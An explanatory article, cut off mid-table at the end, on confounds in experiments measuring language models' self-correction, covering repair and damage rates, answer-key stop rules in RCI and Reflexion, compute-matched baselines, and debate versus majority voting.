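# Confounds in experiments that compare language models' self-correction with external feedback

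## What a self-correction experiment compares

Self-correction is a procedure in which a language model revises its own answer at inference time, after training. The model answers a question, receives criticism of the answer from some source, and uses the criticism to try again. Researchers have applied the procedure to arithmetic, programming, question answering, translation and the removal of offensive language, with conflicting results. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the published work in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found some reports of clear gains and others that revision did nothing or made answers worse. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the experiments compared.

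### One problem through the loop

Christina is planning a party. She needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests will not turn up. She has invited 16 friends and each bag costs $2. How much will she spend?

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the responses of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that period, to this problem. The model subtracted the four absent friends and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which deducted the absentees twice and gave nine bags and $18. The researchers then sent a second prompt: "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The model's review wrongly listed the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which the problem states, as an error, but it deducted the quarter only once and reached 12 bags and $24. A third prompt asked for an improved answer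 based on the problems found, and the model correctly answered $24.

The loop therefore has a first answer, feedback, a revision, and a rule for when to stop revising. Huang and colleagues allowed at most two rounds. Other experimenters stop when the answer no longer changes, or when a program passes its tests. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), the decision depends partly on the critique, because the revision prompt includes an instruction to maintain the original logic if the critique found no errors. Some experimenters skip the written critique and ask for a revised answer straight away.

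The prompts that corrected the gift bag answer can also make a correct answer wrong. In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that 30 days of yogurt would cost him $75. When told to find problems with its answer, it reported one that did not exist and changed the answer to $37.50.

### Where the feedback comes from

In both cases the feedback came from the model that had written the answer. This is intrinsic self-correction, which uses only the same model and the information it had for its first answer. External feedback is information about an answer from outside the model, and some sources would have helped more than others with the gift-bag problem. A calculator would have found no error, since every multiplication in the $18 answer is correct and the model had misread the problem. A second model might have solved the problem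 from scratch and reached a different answer. A person could have pointed out the double discount. The benchmark's answer key could have supplied the number 24, or only the information that 18 is wrong. A correct answer that the procedure can use in either way is called an oracle label. For programming tasks the usual source is a tool that runs the code, and for factual questions it is a search engine.

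Whether models need outside correction matters because outside feedback takes money and labour. Somebody has to write the tests, check the facts or read the answers. For HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote 164 problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each. Training a model to act as critic does not remove the expense. Kamoi and colleagues found that many such projects used more than 100,000 training examples, and that researchers often got these from a stronger model, which is impossible when the model to be improved is already the strongest. If models could correct their answers just by rereading them, a developer would pay only for the extra model calls. For many real tasks, as Huang and colleagues point out, good external feedback is not available at all.

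### Repair, damage and the change in accuracy

The repair rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that one round of revision corrects, as in Christina's problem. The damage rate, b, is the share of right answers that the round makes wrong, as in Terry's. These two rates and the initial accuracy, p, determine the accuracy after the round.

Take N problems. The model gets pN of them right at first and (1 − p)N wrong. Revision repairs f(1 − p)N answers and damages bpN. Nothing else that happens in the round changes the score, because a wrong answer replaced by another wrong answer still counts as wrong. Dividing by N gives

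change in accuracy = (1 − p)f − pb.

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 problems correctly, and a round of revision repairs 30% of its wrong answers and damages 10% of its right ones. Revision then repairs 9 answers and damages 7, so accuracy rises from 70% to 72%. If the model starts at 90% with the same repair and damage rates, revision repairs 3 answers and damages 9, so accuracy falls to 84%. Accuracy stays the same when the starting accuracy is f/(f + b), where f is the repair rate and b is the damage rate. Here that value is 75%, and revision improves accuracy only if the model starts below it.

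Measured cases can be just as lopsided. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted repairs and damage for 29 openly available models on three benchmarks, among them GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Two of his cases happen to have the same repair rate:

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
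|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 230 of 1,319 (17.4%) | 2,921 of 3,270 (89.3%) |
| Wrong answers repaired | 381 (f = 35.0%) | 122 (f = 35.0%) |
| Right answers damaged | 44 (b = 19.1%) | 159 (b = 5.4%) |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The smaller model changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the larger model's rate, yet it shows a much larger gain because it had few right answers to begin with. A paper that reported only the bottom row would make the smaller model look better at revising, when it is actually worse.

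The 17.4% is somewhat suspect. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured 71.0% on the same benchmark for Llama3-8B, a closely related model of the same size. Such a wide gap probably comes more from how each experimenter prompted the model and extracted its answers than from arithmetic ability, and Zhang himself warns that these choices can change the counts. The sum in the table is correct, but it doesn't show how much reasoning went into the 381 repairs.

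Yang and colleagues use the same identity but call 1 − b the "confidence level" and f the "critique score". They asked 11 models each question a second time. Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, with f at 44.9% and b at 8.3%. GPT-4 Turbo changed only 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% because it had so few wrong answers to correct.

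They also changed the wording of the second prompt for Llama3-8B. A prompt that urged criticism raised f slightly, to 47.9%, but raised b much more, to 22.3%. With the same initial accuracy of 71.0%, the identity gives a final accuracy of about 69%, so the new wording turns a seven-point gain into a two-point loss. Whether a model can self-correct therefore depends on the task and the prompt too.

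*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if f and b stay constant over several rounds, accuracy moves towards the balance point, f/(f + b), wherever it began. In the example above, the models at 70% and 90% would both drift to 75%. The predicted curves closely fitted the results of five rounds of revision in tests on eight models, which covered only intrinsic self-correction.

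The identity does not justify applying one model's f to another model with a different p, because a stronger model's remaining errors may be harder. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a more accurate DeepSeek model, and offers harder errors as a hypothesis to explain the difference.

### Spending the same calls on fresh attempts

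One round of the gift-bag loop takes three model calls, one each for the answer, the review and the revision. An experimenter could instead use those calls for independent attempts at the problem, without any feedback.

Self-consistency, also called majority voting, samples several answers independently and takes the most common one. If five attempts at Christina's problem gave 24, 18, 24, 12 and 24, the method would return 24. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and reported that using 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs no answer key, but it works only with answers that a program can match with one another, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It fails when the answer the model gives most often is wrong.

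Best-of-n selection samples n answers, scores each one and returns the answer with the highest score. Its accuracy depends largely on the scorer. Chen and colleagues drew 100 programs per HumanEval problem from Codex-S, an early OpenAI model for writing code. A single sample solved 37.7% of the problems. Choosing the sample to which the model assigned the highest average log-probability per token raised this to 44.5%, and choosing a sample that passed the benchmark's tests raised it to 77.5%.

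That last figure is also a pass@k score, with k equal to 100. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues draw a larger number of samples, n, for each problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the probability that k samples picked at random from the n include a correct one. With five samples, one of them correct, and k = 2, it comes to 1 − 6/10, or 0.4. The benchmark's score is the average over its problems. Pass@k records how often a right answer turns up somewhere in the pile, and it leaves open how a user without the tests would find it. Chen and colleagues accordingly describe it as the best of k samples when an oracle does the picking.

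### Three questions and the comparison each one needs

Kamoi and colleagues distinguish three of the questions covered by "Can language models correct their own mistakes?" Two of them depend on the idea of a best-possible initial response, which is a first answer produced with all the instructions and information that the correction step can use.

| Question | What the procedure may use | Comparison it needs |
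|---|---|---|
| Can a model improve its best first answer alone? | The same model and no new information | Revised answers against best-possible initial responses |
| Can it do so with outside information? | Tools, search results, trained critics and the like | Revised answers against best-possible initial responses, which also draw on that information wherever they can |
| Is the final output better than what other methods produce? | Anything available in real use | Final answers against strong alternatives, such as self-consistency or best-of-n, at comparable computing cost |

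An answer key rules an experiment out for all three, on their account, since nobody who already has the answers needs the model.

The middle row includes the phrase "wherever they can" because a model cannot use some tools until it has written a first answer. A code interpreter cannot run a program that the model has not yet written, so an experiment may fairly withhold it until the correction step. But the model could have consulted a search engine before answering, so if only the correction step can search, a gain may show only that search helps. Such an experiment can still address the last question, where the quality of the first answer does not matter.

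Self-correction can improve on a model's first answers and still be a worse choice than another method. For example, first answers might score 70%, one round of revision might raise that to 76%, and a majority vote over three samples might score 80%.

### Confounds

A confound is a difference between the compared conditions, other than the one being tested, that could produce the result. The simplest self-correction experiment compares answers before and after feedback, but these usually differ in other ways too. The later answer uses more computation and may follow a fuller statement of the task. The rule for stopping may also have protected correct answers from revision, as in the early studies that Huang and colleagues criticised for using the answer key to decide when to stop. Any of these differences can raise the score even if the feedback is useless.

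Missing answer lines can confound these experiments. Scoring programs look for a final answer in the model's text and mark the problem wrong if they cannot find one. If the first attempt breaks off before the answer and the second gives the right one, the program counts a correction, although the model may already have had the right answer in the first attempt. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated changes of this kind from changes between two readable answers. In the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were common, formatting accounted for more of the change in accuracy than changed answers did. On the same models and tasks, self-correction appeared to reduce accuracy with prompts that tended to cut off the revision, and to improve it with repaired prompts.

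A more direct test of the cause forced a readable answer out of reasoning that the models had already written. Across 14 combinations, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent effect of revision and the effect among readable answers. Forcing out an answer is a small new request to the model, so the results may include some real changes of answer. Still, an f computed from the raw scores in such an experiment partly measures how often the model got as far as a readable answer.

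## Correct answers used to decide when to stop

The prompts that turned Christina's $18 into $24 come from Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI). Kim, Baldi and McAleer designed it mainly for an agent that operates web pages, but also tried it on eight sets of arithmetic and common-sense questions in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (2023). GPT-3.5 criticized and revised its answer to each question at most twice. Scores rose on all eight sets, and Kim and colleagues concluded that RCI enhances reasoning and outperforms chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its steps before answering.

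The stop rule is described in an appendix. A program compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop when the two matched. A loop with this rule cannot lower a score, because it never asks the model to revise a correct answer. None of the eight results could therefore have shown a drop, and only the size of the gains was uncertain. The chain-of-thought baselines had one attempt each and no answer key.

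A later appendix gives results without labels, and there the scores fell on seven of the eight sets. These are four of them:

| | With labels: first answer, then RCI | Without labels: first answer, then RCI |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.35% → 85.43% | 77.95% → 72.83% |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 96.06% → 97.64% | 94.48% → 86.61% |
| CommonSenseQA (five options) | 53.15% → 68.11% | 64.56% → 46.06% |
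| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 51.57% → 61.81% | 48.42% → 48.81% |

Kim and colleagues acknowledge beside these figures that, without external feedback, RCI does no better than a single answer and sometimes does worse. The comparison between the two columns is imperfect, because something besides the use of labels must have changed between the runs. First-answer scores on CommonSenseQA differ by 11 points, although labels play no part in a first answer.

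### Reflexion

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model attempted a task, wrote a short reflection on what went wrong, and read the reflection before trying again. One test used 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. After each attempt, a program checked whether the answer exactly matched the correct one. If it did, the loop ended. Otherwise, the model was told that it had failed, wrote a reflection and tried again, until it had failed three times in a row.

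With the relevant Wikipedia passages supplied, GPT-4's score rose from 68% to 80% and GPT-3.5's from 57% to 71%. When the models had to search Wikipedia themselves, GPT-4's score rose from 39% to 51% and GPT-3.5's from 26% to 38%. Shinn and colleagues explain the grading in their main text, but also write that the model corrected its mistakes "without access to the ground truth answer". The model never saw the answer, but the answer was needed to tell it that it had failed. Kim and colleagues objected to Reflexion's need for this kind of success signal, although their own reasoning tests used one to end the loop.

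In one respect Reflexion is the better experiment, because its baselines could also retry the questions they had failed. Shinn and colleagues report that these retries never succeeded, even at a sampling temperature of 0.7, which makes a model vary its answers. This is surprising, because repeated sampling often solved programming problems that Codex had failed at first, and the set of 100 questions is small. They also ran a version in which the model reread its last attempt but wrote no reflection. Adding the reflection raised accuracy by a further 8 points, which is some evidence that the text helps, at least when the loop already has access to the correct answers.

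### Where the answer key gets in

In RCI's reasoning tests, the program uses the labels only to decide when to stop. The review prompt has the same wording for every question and doesn't tell the model that its answer is wrong. But the program sends the prompt only after a wrong answer, so the instruction to find problems is always appropriate. It would not have sent the prompt after a correct answer, such as $75 in the Terry problem.

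In Reflexion, the label also influences the feedback text, because the model is told that its attempt failed before it writes the reflection. How much this reveals depends on the question. It reveals the answer to a yes/no question and rules out one option when there are five, but it barely narrows the possibilities when the answer could be any number or name.

Labels can also leak through the experimenter, who may look at test scores when choosing the number of rounds or the wording of a prompt. Kim and colleagues tested their web agent on MiniWoB++, a collection of small tasks such as clicking a named button. One part of the agent rewrites an action until the computer can execute it, and they capped this loop at three rounds because three gave the best performance on MiniWoB++. They also removed one step of the method from a single task where it hurt performance.

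*Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (2023) reports RCI's success rates on four MiniWoB++ tasks under 12 combinations of loop counts, which indicate how large this effect could be. The recommended combination averages 93.25%. Choosing the best combination separately for each task raises the average to 99.75% with the same model and method. Some of those best scores are probably inflated by luck, since the highest of 12 noisy results tends to be too high. An experimenter can avoid this by choosing the settings on other problems and then running the test once.

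The same objection applies to choosing prompts. Huang and colleagues tried other review prompts and found no gain. They argue that searching for a prompt that improves a benchmark score uses human feedback or labelled examples. The experimenter could have put the same effort into the first prompt and avoided the extra calls.

### The same loop with the labels removed

Huang and colleagues reproduced the RCI and Reflexion loops, then ran them without using the correct answers to decide when to stop. Every question then went through both rounds of correction, instead of leaving the loop once the model answered it correctly. They used RCI's prompts, with added formatting instructions, on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions and 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions. For HotpotQA they used Reflexion's prompt and its 100 questions, but the model had to answer from memory.

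| | First answer | Up to two rounds, with labels | One round, no labels | Two rounds, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

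Using labels to decide when to stop raises accuracy in every row. After two rounds of self-correction without labels, accuracy is below its starting point in every row. Some differences are small. GPT-4's two-point gain on GSM8K is only four questions, because Huang and colleagues tested it on 200 questions from each of the two larger sets to save money.

GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in that round, so it must have changed at least about half of its correct answers to wrong ones. The share is higher if it also corrected any wrong answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this benchmark often look relevant to the question, so a prompt to find problems pushes the model towards another option.

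They also had to choose a version of GPT-3.5, because neither original paper specified one. They chose the June 2023 release after finding that the March release almost always judged its first answer correct. A model like that would rarely repair or damage an answer, so removing the labels would have made much less difference. All of these models are from 2023, and newer ones may have very different repair and damage rates.

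### Why the stop rule produces a gain

The earlier formula for one round extends to many. With f as the repair rate and b as the damage rate, a round turns an accuracy of p into

p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f.

Accuracy stops changing at the balance point, p* = f/(f + b). Subtracting p* from both sides gives

p′ − p* = (1 − f − b)(p − p*).

Each round therefore multiplies the distance from the balance point by the same factor, 1 − f − b. After t rounds, starting from an accuracy of p₀,

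p_t = p* + (1 − f − b)^t (p₀ − p*).

Unless f and b are both 0 or both 1, the distance shrinks to nothing.

A stop rule with labels takes right answers out of the loop, which sets b to zero. The balance point becomes f/f, or 1, for any positive f, and the formula reduces to

p_t = 1 − (1 − f)^t (1 − p₀).

Suppose a model starts at 70%, with f = 0.2 and b = 0.1. Without labels, the first round keeps 63 of every 70 right answers and repairs 6 of the 30 wrong ones, for 69%. With labels it keeps all 70 and still repairs 6, for 76%. Continuing in this way gives:

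| Rounds | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 68.3% | 80.8% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 90.2% |
| 10 | 66.8% | 96.8% |

The model revises equally well in both columns. An experimenter who ran only the version with labels would report a gain of almost 11 points after two rounds, but a user without labels would lose nearly two points.

Yang and colleagues derive the same equations in their 2025 probabilistic model, where using an oracle label is the special case in which the confidence level, 1 − b, equals 1. They class RCI as an example of this case. To test the general formula, they supplied right and wrong first answers so that Llama3-8B started at accuracies from 0% to 100%. After several rounds of revision, the accuracies converged on the same value. When they gave models an oracle verifier, accuracy rose towards 100%.

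The formula also accounts fairly well for Huang and colleagues' results on GSM8K. With labels, GPT-3.5 started with 24.1% of its answers wrong and repaired 8.4 percentage points of them over two rounds. If the repair rate was the same in both rounds, it was about 19%. At that rate, the fall to 75.1% after one round without labels implies a damage rate of about 7%. These two rates predict a score of 74.5% after the second round, and the reported figure is 74.7%. The score fell even though the estimated repair rate was higher than the damage rate, because the model had about three times as many right answers as wrong ones.

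The limit of 100% depends on f staying constant, and real problems differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of the wrong answers in the example have a repair rate of 0.4 and the other half can never be repaired. The average is still 0.2, and the first round with labels still gives 76%. The second round gives 79.6% instead of 80.8%, because a smaller share of the remaining errors can be repaired. Labels still prevent the score from falling, but accuracy can never pass 85%.

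### Guessing with an answer key

Huang and colleagues show that a gain with labels may require little skill. They replace the model's revisions on CommonSenseQA with random guesses and keep the stop rule. Each question has five options, so four remain after a wrong first answer. The following figures are calculated, with no model involved after the first answer.

GPT-3.5 starts at 75.8%. Guessing among the four remaining options corrects a quarter of the 24.2% it got wrong, which adds 6.05 points and brings the score to 81.85%. A second guess, among three options, corrects a third of the remaining 18.15% and brings the score to 87.9%. The model's own two rounds of review and revision reached 89.7%. For GPT-4, two guesses raise the score from 82.0% to 91.0%, higher than the 85.5% reported for revision. Two more guesses would bring either model to 100%.

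This guesser has an advantage over the model because it never repeats a rejected option. The model may well repeat one, because the RCI prompts don't indicate that its answer was wrong. A guesser that picked from all five options each time would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy only to 84.5%, so the model's revisions are better than chance.

The same calculation applies to RCI's original results. On CommonSenseQA, the first score was 53.15%. Two guesses among the untried options would raise it to 76.6%, but Kim and colleagues report 68.11%. The gap is larger on StrategyQA, where reversing every answer that doesn't match the label would score 100% after one round, while RCI scored 61.81%.

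A model could not reach 84.3% on GSM8K by guessing, because the answer can be any number, so it must have worked out the answers it corrected. But it might have corrected just as many by solving each problem again from scratch, without reading its review, if the same labels were used to decide when to stop.

### When a user has a check too

One defense of these experiments is that some users can check whether an answer is right. A programmer can run unit tests, and a mathematician can run a formal proof through a proof checker. Huang and colleagues accept this for code when the problem states clearly what the program must do. In such cases, an experiment with labels estimates what the loop could achieve with a sound verifier, which accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one.

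The estimate applies only if the check works without the correct answer. A proof checker examines each step mechanically and needs no reference solution, though it cannot check whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant. A program can also check a proposed graph colouring without a reference solution, which allowed a later experiment to change only what decides when to stop. RCI's web agent has a more limited check that anyone running it can use. It rewrites an action until the action fits the permitted format. For a school arithmetic problem, the only comparable check requires the correct answer.

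The check must also be accurate enough. In their programming experiments, Shinn and colleagues had GPT-4 write its own unit tests, so the loop used no labels. Accuracy rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, another set of Python tasks. Of the MBPP programs that passed the model's tests, 16% were wrong, compared with about 1% for HumanEval. The loop stopped at these wrong programs because they had passed. When the researchers removed the tests on 50 hard Rust problems, accuracy was 52%, compared with 60% for a single attempt. They explain that the model could no longer tell when to stop and made harmful edits to working code. The difference is only four problems, but the explanation fits the role of b in the formula.

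Running code does not necessarily verify an answer. In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), models check their answers with outside tools and then correct them. For arithmetic, the model writes a short Python program and receives its numerical result and any error message as feedback. If the model misreads the question, the program can run without errors and still return the wrong number. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 fell from 84.0% to 80.7% when the model applied this procedure to every answer. It rose to 91.0% when the researchers used reference answers to select only the wrong answers for correction. If the repairs were the same in both runs, applying the procedure to every answer made about 12% of the model's right answers wrong.

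Even a check available to users can give misleading results if the experimenter uses it for both stopping and scoring. Gou and colleagues also applied CRITIC to offensive text, using Perspective API, a service that rates the toxicity of writing. They stopped the loop when the rating fell below 10%, then used the same service for the final scores. For ChatGPT, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 19.2% to 4.0%. A developer could run this loop in a real product, but the result shows only that it lowers Perspective's rating. Human readers might disagree with the rating in precisely the cases where the loop stops.

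The same problem arises in programming when the loop stops once the code passes the benchmark's hidden tests. Shinn and colleagues say that methods relying on such tests are not eligible for a pass@1 score, which measures a single submission. Their exact-match grading on HotpotQA gives the model a comparable advantage. A fair programming experiment would let the model use the tests a user supplies and keep a separate set for scoring.

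### Giving the baseline the same labels

If an experimenter does use labels, the comparison method should have them too. Gou and colleagues ran such a comparison on factual questions, where CRITIC uses Google to look for evidence. In the variant with labels, the model corrected only its wrong answers. The competing method, rejection sampling, produced fresh answers from scratch and used the correct answers to pick the best. They tested both on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, and ChatGPT's exact-match scores were as follows, with the averages calculated here:

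| | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 51.8% | 72.9% | 32.7% | 52.5% |
| CRITIC, no labels | 62.0% | 75.1% | 40.3% | 59.1% |
| Fresh answers, picked with labels | 60.9% | 82.0% | 42.0% | 61.6% |
| CRITIC, with labels | 69.6% | 80.9% | 44.3% | 64.9% |

CRITIC with labels improves on the first answer by 12.5 points on average. Fresh answers with labels gain 9.2 points without any critique. The 3.3-point difference is a much better estimate of what CRITIC adds, although fresh answers do slightly better on TriviaQA. With text-davinci-003, CRITIC beats fresh answers on all three benchmarks, by an average of 4.5 points.

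Gou and colleagues attribute the difference to the critiques, which can identify errors and suggest how to fix them. But CRITIC could also search the web, while the fresh answers came from the model's memory. Search probably accounts for a good part of the advantage. When they removed it and had ChatGPT criticise its answers from memory, without labels, the average was 53.9%, barely above the first answer. To isolate the effect of the critiques, the fresh attempts would need the same search tool and labels.

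## Baselines with less compute

Two rounds of the gift-bag loop use five model calls. Du and colleagues (2023) proposed multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question and then revise their answers after reading one another's. Three copies produce nine answers over two rounds of revision. Such a procedure may beat a single call even if the feedback contributes nothing, because extra answers can raise a score by themselves.

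Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 70% of independent attempts and gives the same wrong answer in the rest. A majority vote is right 78.4% of the time with three attempts and 90.1% with nine, although the model never reviews or revises its answers. A debate that generates nine answers and reaches 85% accuracy would score 15 points higher than a single attempt but about five points lower than the nine-attempt vote.

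A compute-matched baseline gives the comparison method the same budget as the self-correction procedure. The experimenter must still decide what counts toward the budget and what the baseline may do with its calls, and either decision can change which method wins.

### What to count

Counting answers is simplest, but it leaves out the review in the gift-bag loop, which may take as long to write as an answer. Counting calls includes the review, but counts a one-word verdict the same as a long proof. Counting tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, corrects for length. It also includes the earlier conversation, all of which the model has to read at each call.

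Suppose a question is 100 tokens long and every reply is 200, and ignore the short instructions between them. In a loop, the first call reads 100 tokens, the second 300 and the third 500. A fresh attempt always reads 100. For a question of q tokens and replies of r tokens, n calls in one conversation read

nq + rn(n − 1)/2

tokens, and the second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. The last column below uses the peak price of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, as listed by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*

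| Calls | Tokens read, one conversation | Tokens read, fresh attempts | Tokens written, either way | Fresh attempts for the loop's tokens | Fresh attempts for the loop's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 900 | 300 | 600 | 5 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 500 | 1,000 | 11.7 | 7.2 |
| 9 | 8,100 | 900 | 1,800 | 33 | 17 |

If each method were allowed nine calls, the loop would cost nearly twice as much money as fresh attempts. Some providers charge less for text that the model has already read, which narrows the gap. Fresh attempts can also finish sooner because they can run simultaneously, while each step of a loop has to wait for the one before.

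Methods with the same budget cap can use different amounts of compute. Yang, Li and colleagues capped two methods at four times the allowance for a single answer. The first generated three answers and had the model choose between them. The second wrote a critique and revised the answer only if the critique found a problem. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 60 competition mathematics problems, the first method used nearly twice as much compute as the second. The researchers could test the second method on only two of their five cheaper models, because the others' context windows were too small for a full-length critique and an answer.

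Choosing between answers also uses compute. The same researchers list seven earlier studies that used a model to help choose, and only two of them counted that model's calls toward the compute budget.

### What the baseline may use

If the self-correction procedure has no outside checker, the natural baseline is self-consistency. It works badly when a model's wrong attempts tend to give the same answer. Suppose a model deducts Christina's absent friends twice in 60% of its attempts, giving $18, and reaches $24 in the other 40%. A vote over three attempts is then right 35.2% of the time and a vote over nine only 26.7%, so adding votes lowers accuracy. If the wrong attempts instead produced many different sums, $24 would usually win with 40% of the votes.

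Majority voting can score lower than a single attempt even when a model's average accuracy on a benchmark is above 50%. For example, a model might be right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, and give the same wrong answer whenever it misses a given question. Its single attempts average 60%, but majority voting over nine answers scores 54.9%.

Voting also needs at least three answers to be of much use. Two answers either agree or tie, and if ties go to the first answer, as they did in the experiments of Yang, Li and colleagues, the vote always returns the first answer. An experimenter who matched one revision with a two-answer vote would therefore have a baseline no better than the first answer alone.

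Programs and essays rarely match word for word, so voting on them requires another way to group them. A model can judge the candidates instead, but its calls then count toward the compute budget. On mathematics, where both methods are possible, the judge chose correctly in 186 of 292 sets of three answers and voting in 182, a difference that could be due to chance. Voting used 12–21% less compute.

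If the correction loop can use a checker, the baseline needs it too. The baseline can then draw up to k fresh answers until one passes, and with a sound checker its accuracy is pass@k. Comparing a code-repair loop with an unchecked majority vote would attribute gains from the tests to the repairs.

Programming problems often include a few public examples, while hidden tests determine the score. The baseline can submit whichever program passes the most public examples. Yang, Li and colleagues compared selection methods on the same saved programs, three for each of 100 problems from each of five models. When a model judge chose the program, 376 of 500 submissions were correct, 8.6 percentage points worse than a single attempt. Most of the loss came from cases where the judge returned no usable choice, and submitting the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437. Selecting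 by public examples raised it to 453. A self-correction method could therefore have easily beaten the original judge without improving on a better-built baseline.

Resampling is harder when actions have lasting effects, because an agent that has already sent a message or deleted a file can't start again unless the experimenter resets the environment. On 160 tasks in simulated apps, the same researchers had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash review its progress every two steps. It completed 55 tasks with these reviews and 78 in a single attempt without them. The single attempt is the weakest baseline, so the extra calls did not help here.

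### Debate and voting

Huang and colleagues repeated Du and colleagues' debate with the same prompts, three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds. Du and colleagues had used 100 examples and compared debate with a vote over three answers. The replication used all 1,319 GSM8K test questions and gave voting as many answers as debate:

| Answers per question | Debate | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary prompt) | 76.7% | 76.7% |
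| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% (one round) | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% (two rounds) | 88.2% |

Debate gains more than six points over a single answer and slightly outperforms the three-answer vote. When both methods use nine answers, debate scores 5.2 points lower than the vote, a difference of about 69 questions. The gap at equal compute is probably larger, because debate also requires the model to process the other answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is better understood as a way for the model to find agreement among several answers.

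They ran the debate only with the March 2023 release of GPT-3.5, so the result might not carry over to later models.

In the replication, six-answer voting gained 8.6 points without any labels, about the same as the 8.4 points that GPT-3.5 gained on GSM8K in the earlier loop, which used labels to decide when to stop. The comparison is loose because the loop used the June release. Voting also took six calls per question, while the loop averaged fewer than two because it made extra calls only after wrong answers. A user without labels could still get a similar improvement by voting.

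*Debate or Vote* (2025) offers a mathematical explanation for debate's weak results. It treats an agent's belief as a collection of weights on the possible answers, which grow as the agent hears each answer from its neighbours. An urn of balls illustrates the idea. Suppose an agent's urn holds ten balls, six of them for the right answer, so its belief in that answer is 60%. A neighbour with the same belief gives the right answer 60% of the time. Adding a ball for the neighbour's answer changes the agent's belief to 7/11 or 6/11, and the average is

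0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6.

In this model, the agent's belief changes after each exchange, but the expected change is zero, which makes the process a martingale. If the model describes real debates, most of the improvement comes from the vote. *Debate or Vote* reports experiments that support this conclusion. Huang and colleagues' figures also fit reasonably well, because both rounds of debate scored within a point of the vote over three answers.

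The theorem assumes that the neighbours' average belief matches the agent's own and that every answer counts equally. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses it alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025) that gives conditions under which debate can beat the initial majority vote. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes two changes to help debate beat that vote. More diverse starting answers raise the chance that at least one is right, and weighting answers by confidence helps if more confident answers are more likely to be correct.

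In the urn example, suppose a right answer comes with enough confidence to add two balls, while a wrong answer adds one. The average belief rises to 0.6 × 8/12 + 0.4 × 6/11, or about 61.8%. If the model is more confident when it is wrong, weighting by confidence lowers the average. The disagreement is therefore about whether models can recognise better arguments in one another's answers, or at least attach more confidence to right ones, an ability that repeating an exchange will not create.

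### Repairing a program or writing another

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared code repair with fresh sampling, with the same tests available to both. In the repair method, a model wrote one or more programs and ran them. For each failure, it read the error message, explained what was wrong and wrote a repaired program. The baseline used its budget to write new programs instead. Each method succeeded if any of its programs passed all the tests.

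They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on HumanEval and on 300 harder problems from APPS, a collection of programming tasks. They varied the number of initial programs and the number of repairs for each. GPT-4's results on APPS depended on the split:

| Initial programs | Repairs for each | Maximum programs | Pass rate relative to the same number of fresh programs |
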